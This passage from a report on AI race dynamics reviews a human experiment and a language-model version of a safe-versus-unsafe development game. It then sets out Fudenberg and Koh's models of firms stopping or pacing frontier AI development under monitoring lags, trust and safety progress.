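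Participants were not limited to those four strategies. Against a rival that starts safe and then copies, a player who stays safe for four rounds and is unsafe from then on can expect about 64 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. So even the equilibrium in copying strategies depends on restricting players to the four, and the experiment doesn't cleanly test equilibrium play in the full game.

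### Copying and falling behind

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the other player in the previous round. In one regression, it multiplied the odds by 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 70%. The size of this effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play. Its estimate is less than half as large as that of the comparable regression without this allowance, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

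The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice. For players who had just been unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, but this is hard to interpret because unsafe play itself puts players ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all the findings about copying and position are exploratory.

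The rules also gave trailing players a reason to play unsafe other than fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn more in each round by playing unsafe, at no risk. In real AI development, a company that is behind can still be harmed by its own accidents.

Fernández Domingos and Han explain the results with an evolutionary model of the four strategies. When success strongly guides imitation, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost no unsafe play at 90%, which is far from what people did. The model fits best when β, which sets how strongly success guides imitation, is 0.01. At that value, a player copies someone who earns 20 units more with a probability of only 55%. The fitted model does predict more unsafe play in the 10% group, but it gets close to the observed rates largely by making players behave almost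 at random.

### Limited reasoning and noisy choice

Imitation is one form of bounded rationality, which means decision-making with limited time, information and ability to calculate. Behavioural economists often use two others, level-k reasoning and quantal response, and both can be applied to the two-plan version of the experiment.

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher level plays the best response to the level below. Suppose level-0 players pick one of the two plans at random. At a maximum risk of 10%, every higher level plays unsafe. At 60%, a level-1 player expects a 50% chance that its rival plays safe, which is below the 68% needed for safe to be the better response, so it plays unsafe, and so does every higher level. At 90%, the chance needed is only 3%, so every level above 0 plays safe.

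That would be a sharp change between 60% and 90%, but people's behaviour did not change. The prediction also depends on the level-0 rule. If level-0 players are always unsafe, every level is unsafe in all three groups, because even at 90% the best response to an unsafe rival is to be unsafe (6.8 compared with 5.4). If level-0 players are always safe, higher levels are unsafe only at 10%. For an AI company, the level-0 rule is an assumption about what an unthinking competitor does, and it isn't obvious whether such a competitor would race, continue its current plans or follow the industry leader.

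Quantal response assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that mistakes are rarer the more they reduce the payoff. A common version uses the same formula as the imitation rule above, but players compare the expected payoffs of their own options instead of looking at what others have earned. In a quantal response equilibrium, they also correctly anticipate how often their rivals will make mistakes. If we set the level of noise so that 64% of players are unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, the formula gives 52% unsafe when it is 60% and 43% when it is 90%.

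The middle figure is fairly close to the observed 56%, but the last is too low, and changing the amount of noise can't fix it. At 90%, unsafe play is advantageous only if the rival is at least 97% likely to be unsafe. The theory therefore allows the share of unsafe players to be below half or close to 100%, but not 56%. A serious test would have to model the choices round by round, since a little unsafe play can be advantageous even at 90%.

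Fernández Domingos and Han do not fit either theory to their data, and neither do Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a companion study in which language models play the same game. Fitting the theories would be worthwhile because they imply different remedies. If companies race because they expect their rivals to race without thinking, better information about those rivals could help, but if they race because they misjudge the risk, they need better information about the technology.

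### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly small and inexpensive ones, each play against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22% and 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human figure of 56%.

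The models also responded differently to risk. Pham and colleagues report the share of unsafe choices at each risk level for five of the models, based on ten races per cell.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
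| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk. It played unsafe on essentially every decision at 10% risk and on almost none at 90%. This was closer than anything people did to the prediction of the evolutionary model with strong imitation.

Each model was also more uniform than the human participants. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the histories of the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human histories fell into all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A model whose average matches the human one can therefore be a poor substitute for a group of people. GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the right average, but the rival's last move, which is the best predictor of what people do, is a weak predictor of its choices.

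Only the two OpenAI models were tested in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate shows the steady increase one might expect from the multi-team version of the model by Han and colleagues. But adding players also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt, and there was no matching two-player condition, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of competition itself.

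It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. Its behaviour could also change when the researchers changed which of two meaningless letters meant "safe". Larger models would probably do better on such a test, but a plausible series of moves isn't evidence that they would.

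### Standing in for a board

The experimental percentages are very weak evidence of how often AI companies will cut corners. The prize was £2, a single unsafe choice earned about 3 pence more than a safe one, and the session took about 20 minutes. A board has far more at stake, as well as more time, expert staff and legal duties, which might make its decisions more consistent than a volunteer's. But boards face few situations like this one, so they have little chance to learn from mistakes, and the people who run AI companies may be unusually willing to take risks.

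The game differs from the industry in ways that matter however clever the players are. Participants knew exactly how far ahead their rival was and what it had just done. They couldn't talk or make agreements, though expert role-play exercises can allow both. They also couldn't pause, since even a safe choice moved the company forward. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment left out the danger in most of this report's other models, a disaster that also harms those who were careful.

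The tendency to answer a rival's conduct with the same conduct seems most likely to carry over to executives. Fernández Domingos and Han note that such strategies are among those researchers most often infer from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, and evidence from many games is a better guide than evidence from one. The finding that risk attitudes did not predict behaviour is less informative. It might mean that the situation matters more than who is in charge, but a choice among gambles worth at most £1.40 is a crude measure of how someone would treat a catastrophic risk.

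Prompted language models are even weaker stand-ins. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from cautious to keen on risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to play. If someone simulates a board this way, much of the result will therefore come from how they described its members. Such simulations could still help researchers find confusing instructions before paying human participants.

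Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments add monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns. It would also be useful to make one player pause at a random moment and record what the other does. Because the experimenter would choose the pause, the other player could not be reacting to whatever had led the first to stop. Researchers would also see a response that ordinary play might never produce.

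## Stopping for good when rivals cannot be fully seen or trusted

The experiments above do not show what a developer would do if it learned that its rival had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how a rational firm would respond, then examine what changes if the news arrives late or if the rival might be a firm that never stops. This section uses the model and proofs from the July 2026 working paper. MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a later version from November, so some details may have changed.

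The model has two identical firms that start level and advance at the same constant speed until each stops for good. A firm keeps earning after it stops, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a firm can advance a little further while its rival stands still. The advance would raise all its future profits by some proportion, but a disaster would destroy all of them. The firm therefore continues as long as its proportional profit growth is above the hazard rate. If its future profits are worth 100, and a short advance would raise them by 0.8% at a 0.2% risk of disaster, it gains 0.8 and loses 0.2 on average. The discount rate does not affect this comparison, because the expected gain and loss are both proportions of the same future profits, so a more patient firm would not stop any sooner.

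In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for market share. A firm with technology x and a rival at y earns profit in proportion to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is a prize that grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The rest is the firm's share of it, and γ measures how strongly a lead affects that share. The hazard rate at date t is λ₀e^(κt). Take β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, with time in arbitrary units. When the firms are level, each has half the market, and the profit growth from advancing alone is β + γ/2, or 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 at

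t = (1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀] = 2.5 ln 4 ≈ 3.47.

A firm that stops at this date has assumed at every moment of the race that its rival will stay at its current level, although the rival is advancing just as fast. The firm keeps expecting to gain market share and never does, so it overestimates the profit from further progress. Fudenberg and Koh use this false assumption as a benchmark and don't claim that real firms make it. If a firm this optimistic would stop at 3.47, a firm with correct beliefs has no reason to go further, provided that its rival stops when it does.

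### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

With perfect information, the rival does stop, and the proof works backwards from the last firm still racing.

If one firm has already stopped by date 3.47, the other now faces a frozen rival. The frozen-rival calculation is therefore correct, and the remaining firm stops at once. If its rival stopped some time earlier, the remaining firm already has most of the market and even less to gain from continuing.

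Suppose both firms are still racing at 3.47. If firm A stops, firm B sees this and, as the last firm racing, stops too. If A continues, its best case is that B makes no further progress, since B's progress only hurts A. Even in that case, continuing is no better for A than stopping at 3.47, and it is worse after that date. So A stops, and neither firm goes past 3.47 in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same argument works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

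Near the ceiling, the firms are in an assurance game, but the equilibrium in which both keep racing disappears because each can stop visibly and permanently.

### The floor, and what the firms would have preferred

The lower bound comes from a firm whose rival never advances from its starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist, although in the market-share example it can still take customers from its rival. Its profit growth at date t is β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1), which falls over time and equals the rising hazard at about t = 1.91.

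The last firm to stop always has a rival that has advanced at least as far as the monopolist's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a stronger rival makes a firm's own progress more valuable in proportion to its profits, so the last firm goes at least as far as the monopolist would. The remaining possibility, that both firms stop together before 1.91, can't be an equilibrium because either firm would gain by waiting a moment, seeing the other stop, and carrying on alone.

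The table also shows the date the firms would choose if they could commit to stopping together. Neither firm gains market share when they move together, so profits grow at only 0.3, and the hazard passes that level much sooner.

| Development ends at | Date | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| The best joint date | 1.01 | 22% |
| The floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| The ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

At a discount rate of 0.1, each firm's expected payoff is about 45% higher if both stop at the best joint date than if they stop at the ceiling. But neither firm can rely on the other to stop at that date, 1.01, because the hazard there is 0.3 and a firm racing alone would still increase its profits at a rate of about 0.8. Perfect information and complete trust therefore limit the race, but with these numbers they still let it continue to a dangerous point.

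If market shares did not respond to technology (γ = 0), the floor and ceiling would both fall to 1.01, so competition for share accounts for the whole excess. The gap between the floor and ceiling does not reliably show how large that excess is. In another example, where capability lowers production costs, the floor and ceiling are close, at 0.51 and 0.59, but the formulas imply that firms able to commit to a common stopping date would not have started developing.

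Within these limits, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different dates below it. A firm that stops early restrains its rival somewhat, because the rival soon has most of the available market. With the numbers above, if one firm stopped at 1, the other would stop at about 2.33, and the chance of disaster would fall from 78% to 54%. But the first firm would lose so much business that it prefers to wait. In the equilibrium where one firm is expected to stop first, Fudenberg and Koh find that it stops early only when γ is above about 1.8, because the rival then reacts strongly enough to make up for the lost business.

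### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm may take time to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume the news arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped. Until it arrives, the firm can't be sure whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

To isolate the effect of the lag, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example. A firm's profit grows at rate a = 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at rate b = 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard rate is constant at λ = 1, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. Because the hazard rate is above 0.5 from the start, the ceiling is zero, and both firms would stop immediately if they had perfect information.

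In units of current profit, stopping together is worth 1/r, or 10. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − a + b), or 1.18, because disaster is eventually certain. Stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74, because the firm gives up growth without ending the danger. The next table shows how the lag affects a firm that stops first and a firm that keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped.

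| Average lag | Stops first | Stops second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.86 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

At a lag of 15, stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. If news is at least this slow, endless racing is an equilibrium. Each firm knows that its rival would probably still be racing when the disaster came, so stopping alone would cost it profit for very little safety. In general, the news rate below which this happens is

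ω = ra / (λ − a + b).

In this equilibrium, each firm intends to stop as soon as it learns that the other has stopped. Both keep racing because news of a stop would travel slowly, and neither ever receives such news because neither stops. An observer who sees that the firms never pause might therefore wrongly conclude that neither would match a pause by the other.

Delay seems a fairly mild problem in this example, though. The average time to disaster is 1, so with a lag of 15 the rival has only a 6% chance of hearing about the stop before the disaster. If the lag is any shorter, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag would have to be below 7 to rule out endless racing, so news must travel faster when the technology is less dangerous. Even when news is slow, an immediate joint stop is also an equilibrium, and the model doesn't determine which of the two the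 firms would reach.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Once news travels fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm still has another reason to delay stopping. At every lag in the table, the firm that stops second does better than the one that stops first, because it keeps growing while its rival stands still. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop first, even though waiting harms them both. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition.

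Faster news makes the contest shorter. At an average lag of 0.1, stopping second is worth only 0.63 more than stopping first, while each firm loses about 0.7 if both race on for another 0.1 units of time, so neither would wait long for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

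With these numbers, that guarantee applies only when the average lag is below about 0.05, a twentieth of the average time to disaster. When the lag is longer but still below 15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium unless a disaster comes first, but Fudenberg and Koh give no comparable limit on how long they take to stop.

The model also assumes that a firm can't pretend to have stopped. A firm that is still racing would want its rival to believe it had stopped, so an announcement alone proves little. In practice, the lag is the time an outsider needs to confirm that training has ended everywhere, including on unreleased models. Inspectors might manage that for a few large data centres, but proving that no research is going on at all is much harder.

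In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, so no firm can secretly break a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies verified pauses between two countries, where secret breaches are possible. There, an agreement holds only while each side would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A rival that is already level leaves less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring, which can eventually cost more than the countries are willing to pay. Fast news lets a firm know that a rival has stopped, but if stopping is reversible, the firm must also learn quickly when the rival starts again.

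### When the rival might never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability p, independently of the other, and is otherwise a "crazy" type that never stops. A sane firm would also never stop if it thought the hazard was much lower.

A rational firm now has two ways to end the race. It can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both firms can stop at the same moment because each expects the other to, without waiting for proof.

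Take an average lag of 2.5. Stopping first is worth 2.86 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it is not, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. The firm is therefore willing to go first if

2.86p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18,

which means that p must be at least 20.6%.

If the rational firms are supposed to stop together, a firm can instead keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. That is worth 5 if the rival is rational and 1.18 if it is crazy. Stopping on schedule is better if

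10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5p + 1.18(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 8.0%. These two thresholds create three zones of trust.

- Below 8.0%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.
- Between 8.0% and 20.6%, rational firms may stop immediately or may race forever. Both are equilibria, and neither firm is willing to go first to settle the matter.
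- Above 20.6%, it pays to stop first if the rival is unlikely to do so. Two rational firms could still race forever, but only with limited probability. At p = 50%, it is at most 7%.

In the low zone, a rational firm that races looks exactly like a crazy one, so experience never corrects the firms' suspicions. The same happens when two developers misread each other in an assurance game.

The percentages are low because the example makes racing so bad and a joint stop so good. Even a firm that is 75% sure its rival will never stop would be willing to stop first. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1 (about 6% a year instead of 2%, if a unit of time is five years). By the same formulas, stopping together then requires p to be at least 62%, and a firm would not stop first however much it trusted its rival.

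"High trust" also describes what firms are willing to do, not how safe they are. If either firm is crazy, it races on alone and the disaster still happens. Even when rational firms stop at once, the chance of avoiding disaster is only p², the probability that both firms are rational. That is 25% when p is 50%, and p would have to be about 95% to reduce the risk to 10%. At lower values of p, the more urgent problem is that some firms won't stop, which better coordination among the others can't solve.

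### How faster news can make things worse

More transparency might seem bound to help. But it affects the two ways of stopping differently, as the table shows for the original numbers.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Quick confirmation that a firm has stopped helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines an arrangement to stop together, because waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped adds little risk. A firm that waits years for proof runs a large risk of disaster in the meantime, but if proof takes only a week, both firms may as well wait.

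A partial improvement in monitoring can remove the only safe equilibrium. Firms that put p at 8.3% can stop together at a lag of 2.5. If better monitoring shortens the lag to 1, they can no longer stop together and stopping first is not yet worthwhile, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a lag of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile, which creates a different safe equilibrium and makes early stopping possible again.

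How much this reversal matters for the design of monitoring depends on how much the firms already trust each other. With the original numbers, it happens only when p is between about 7% and 12%. With the higher discount rate and lower hazard, it happens between about 57% and 70%, a range that real companies might plausibly be in. It also requires rational firms to have settled on a common stopping date despite trusting each other so little. If they were going to race anyway, shortening the lag would not hurt them.

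### Changing the assumptions

Real races involve more than two firms, and the firms differ. The perfect-information ceiling still holds with more firms, as explained above, but trust becomes harder to maintain. If each firm has a 95% chance of being rational, the chance that all are rational is 90% with two firms and 77% with five. More firms can also intensify competition, as in the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

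The firms in *Racing to Ruin* also have equally advanced technology whenever one first stops. If a real leader stopped, its rivals could catch up without adding to the danger, because the hazard depends on the most advanced technology. The leader would lose its lead as well as its growth, so it has a reason to continue that the model leaves out.

The hazard might also depend on how many firms are racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the ceiling then depends on the hazard that one firm creates alone. If two active firms create twice as much danger as one, the ceiling in the market-share example stays at 3.47, but the chance of disaster if both firms race to it is 95% instead of 78%. They also conjecture that a firm that stops could embolden its rival, which would then face less danger.

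A more serious limitation is that both firms know the hazard rate, meaning exactly how likely disaster is at each level of technology, though not when it will strike. If the firms in the market-share example believed the hazard was half its true level, their ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20, and the chance of disaster by that point would be 97%. Surviving would probably add to the error, because firms unsure of the hazard would take each uneventful year as evidence that it is low. If firms disagree about the hazard, one that sees little danger may race for so long that its rivals can't tell it from the crazy type.

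The proof of the ceiling also requires stopping to be permanent. If a firm can resume, its rival no longer faces a competitor whose position is fixed, and the last step of the argument fails. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could sustain racing beyond the ceiling or, more hopefully, support stopping below it. Their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* studies reversible pauses and hidden internal models directly.

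The assumption that existing systems are harmless once development ends matters just as much. Suppose instead that the hazard stays at whatever level the most advanced system has reached. A firm then lives with that danger whether it stops or not, so only the additional danger from going further can hold it back. Fudenberg and Koh show that the frozen-rival firm now stops when its profit growth falls to

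λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with further progress.

In the market-share example, the hazard grows at 40% per unit of time, so this expression is always below 0.4. Profit growth for level firms is 0.8, so the firm never stops and the ceiling of 3.47 disappears. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology gives firms even less reason to stop, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect. In the original model, by contrast, a more dangerous technology always lowers the ceiling. Whether fear restrains the race therefore depends on whether stopping removes the danger.

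## Pacing development to match safety

If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, fear of disaster may not restrain a race at all. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) adds safety research that continues while firms wait, reducing the danger over time. Firms can restart after a pause, unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, and they can also choose to pace, developing no faster than safety advances. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, similarly calls for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

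### Speeds, safety and profits

Two firms each raise their capability at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety rises at a fixed rate g, which is below 1 and doesn't depend on what the firms do. D is how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. A disaster is possible only when D is positive. It then arrives at a hazard rate λ(D), which never falls as D grows, and permanently ends both firms' profits.

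A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit proportional to e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. Its profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases.

Suppose both firms are exactly level with safety. If they pace, they move at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β), and they never face any danger. With a discount rate of r, this is worth

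1 / (r − g(α − β))

to each firm, per unit of its current profit. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms pull away from safety at speed 1 − g and the hazard begins. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that hazard in one number, the effective hazard, λ_eff. It is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Racing is then worth

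1 / (r − (α − β) + λ_eff).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, with time in arbitrary units, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing 1/2.9, or 0.345. These payoffs exclude losses to anyone other than the firms. Racing forever makes a disaster certain, but the firms discount the future so heavily that avoiding it completely raises their payoff by only 16%.

### When racing and pacing are equilibria

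In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every situation. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race while they are behind safety and pace once they reach it. If they are already past it, they pause until safety catches up, or race if they are so far past it that waiting isn't worthwhile. A firm that is behind its rival always races to catch up. The leader does what is best for itself given that response, which often means slowing down until the rival draws level.

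Fudenberg and Koh first look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. Two cutoffs determine which strategy profiles are equilibria of this kind.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

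The lower cutoff is the hazard at which joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same to the firms. If one of two pacing firms speeds up, its rival is now behind and races too, so the first firm never opens a gap and both end up racing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever the firms prefer it to racing together.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms would rather race to certain disaster than pace development. This is a deadlock game, so better coordination would not help. Between the cutoffs, the firms face an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma doesn't arise here because rivals see each other's moves and respond immediately.

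The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader faces a rival that always races. While the leader stays level with safety instead of racing, it avoids the hazard but moves slower by 1 − g, which reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. The cutoff does not depend on β because the rival moves at full speed either way. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by pacing for a while even though its rival will never cooperate, so racing everywhere cannot be an equilibrium.

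If two firms start level and both race forever, neither ever leads. Neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because its rival's capability would still determine the hazard. Joint racing from a tie is therefore a Nash equilibrium at any level of hazard. The racing profile is ruled out above the upper cutoff only if each firm's plan must also be sensible when that firm leads, even though this never happens while both race.

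### One slowdown with two endings

Between the cutoffs, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a small leader has a capability of 0.20, level with safety, and its rival is at 0.10. The leader slows to speed 0.5 while the rival continues at full speed, so the rival catches up after 0.2 time units.

The leader's discounted profit shrinks at rate r + β − gα = 3 during that time, so the profit from that period is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3, or 0.150. The rest of its payoff is e^(−0.6), or 0.549, times the value to the leader of what the firms do once they are level.

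| What the leader does | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|
| Races from the start | 0.3448 |
| Slows until caught, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows until caught, then both pace | 0.3699 |

Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader only if the rival will pace its own development after catching up. The leader can't tell whether it will from how it acts while behind, because even a cooperative rival would race until it caught up. The leader might therefore mistake the rival's sprint for a refusal to cooperate. A cooperative rival even has a strategic reason to sprint, because the sooner it catches up, the less the leader loses by waiting.

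Other models predict a different first response. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which competitors slow down when a company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously.

The leader also must not be too far ahead. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is past safety, the formulas imply that a leader level with safety will wait for its rival only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a bigger lead it races forever, even under the pacing profile, because it would lose too much by giving up its lead. In the technology-sharing bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, a gap could also be too small for a deal, but here the smallest gaps are the easiest to close.

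Pacing is also hard to start late. With the same constant hazard, level firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.062 past safety, a distance they would cover in one eighth of a time unit of racing. Beyond that, they race even under the pacing profile. The limit depends heavily on how the hazard grows. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to D, with the same effective hazard of 0.9, firms will pause even when they are more than 0.5 past safety.

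A leader whose development has passed safety may also race a little further before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh find an example with an effective hazard just above the upper cutoff. An observer could therefore see a leader accelerate first and cooperate later, even where only the pacing profile survives.

### Threats that keep firms pacing

With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that stopped pacing would get 1/(r − α + βg + 0.9) = 1/2.4, or 0.417, if its rival did not respond. This is more than the 0.40 it gets from pacing. If its rival immediately raced too, it would get only 0.345. The firms therefore keep pacing because each expects the other to race in response, although this never happens in equilibrium.

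In the strategies discussed so far, a rival responds by racing while it is behind. Fudenberg and Koh also study strategies that depend on the whole history, including a grim trigger. Under the grim trigger, both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then a best response to racing in every situation. Under this condition, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to racing together.

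If a constant hazard is above (1 − g)α, the threat to race forever is not credible, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down. But the firms no longer need that threat to keep them pacing. At a hazard of 1.1, for example, a breach is worth only 1/2.6, or 0.385, even if rivals never respond, so a firm does better by pacing.

Grim triggers are dangerous if firms make mistakes. Suppose false alarms about a breach occur on average once every ten time units, and each one starts a permanent race. A false alarm eventually occurs, and the race that follows ends in disaster. Yet pacing is still worth 0.398 to each firm, almost as much as before, so neither has much reason to ask for a more forgiving arrangement, and their acceptance of the grim trigger is poor evidence that it is safe.

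### What holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium

Once strategies can depend on history, many other patterns of behaviour become possible, and some are better for the firms than pacing but more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh construct one in which the firms take turns, with one racing while the other waits. This requires the firms to be fairly patient. With a discount rate of 1.2, a constant hazard of 0.6 and the other numbers unchanged, taking turns gives each firm a payoff of more than 5, compared with 1.43 from pacing. A firm's profit rises so fast while it is ahead that a long turn in front is worth the wait and the risk. Cooperation between developers can therefore be hazardous, because the frontier passes safety during the first turn.

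Two results hold across all subgame-perfect equilibria. The first applies when risk is low, with an effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β). If the firms are also impatient enough that r + λ_eff exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), firms that start level with safety always race forever, whatever they promise or threaten. In the example, this impatience threshold is 5 and the condition fails with r at 3, so the theorem does not rule out every form of cooperation.

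The other result puts an upper limit on risk when r is above α and g is above one half. A firm can always guarantee itself the value of racing. It may be able to guarantee more by pausing, because its rival then becomes the leader and has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which also protects the paused firm. No equilibrium can give a firm less than the most it can guarantee itself, which rules out equilibria with too much risk. When that amount exceeds the value of racing, perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium either.

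This second guarantee is rather weak. With g at 0.9 and a constant hazard, the racing profile stops being a Markov perfect equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. In the same case, the general argument rules out perpetual racing at a hazard of 20 but not at 10. Perpetual racing may be impossible at much lower hazards, but this proof doesn't show that.

### Faster safety research

Faster safety progress could encourage racing by making it less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away from safety more slowly. But it also lets pacing firms grow faster, so they give up less by being careful. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first when the hazard rises steadily with distance or levels off. In those cases, faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain in their model. Greater patience also helps sustain pacing, because patient firms care more about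 the higher hazards that come later in a race.

Faster safety progress can remove the racing equilibrium only if the danger rises steeply enough. Suppose the hazard is κD. As g approaches 1, the ratio of the effective hazard to 1 − g rises towards κ/(r − α + β), which is κ/2 in the example. The racing equilibrium disappears only if this ratio exceeds α, which is 2 in the example. If κ is 4 or less, no rate of safety progress below 1 removes racing, and the firms still need to coordinate.

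The example's effective hazard of 0.9 corresponds to a steeper slope, with κ at about 6.4. At that slope, raising g from 0.5 to about two thirds is enough to rule out the racing profile. Funding safety research could therefore prevent racing without an agreement, but only for a technology whose risks grow quickly once it gets ahead of safety.

### Models the rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers build models internally and release them later. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, during which only the firm that built a new model can see it. The model starts to affect profits and danger when the firm deploys it.

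A firm that breaks away from pacing can now race for L time units before its rival finds out and races too. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead for good because its rival can't go faster than full speed. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, breaking away is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing and the second covers the race that follows. The total rises with L, from 0.345 when there is no lag towards 0.417 when the lag is very long. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when

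L = (1/2.4) ln[(1/2.4 − 1/2.9) / (1/2.4 − 0.40)] ≈ 0.61.

If the lag is any longer, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. At exactly this lag, a firm that broke away would gain a lead of about 0.30, which would make its profits 36% higher than those of two level firms at the same frontier.

The same calculation for other hazards shows how much transparency the firms need.

| Constant hazard | Pacing is worth | Racing is worth | Longest lag |
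|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.40 | 0.333 or less | No limit |

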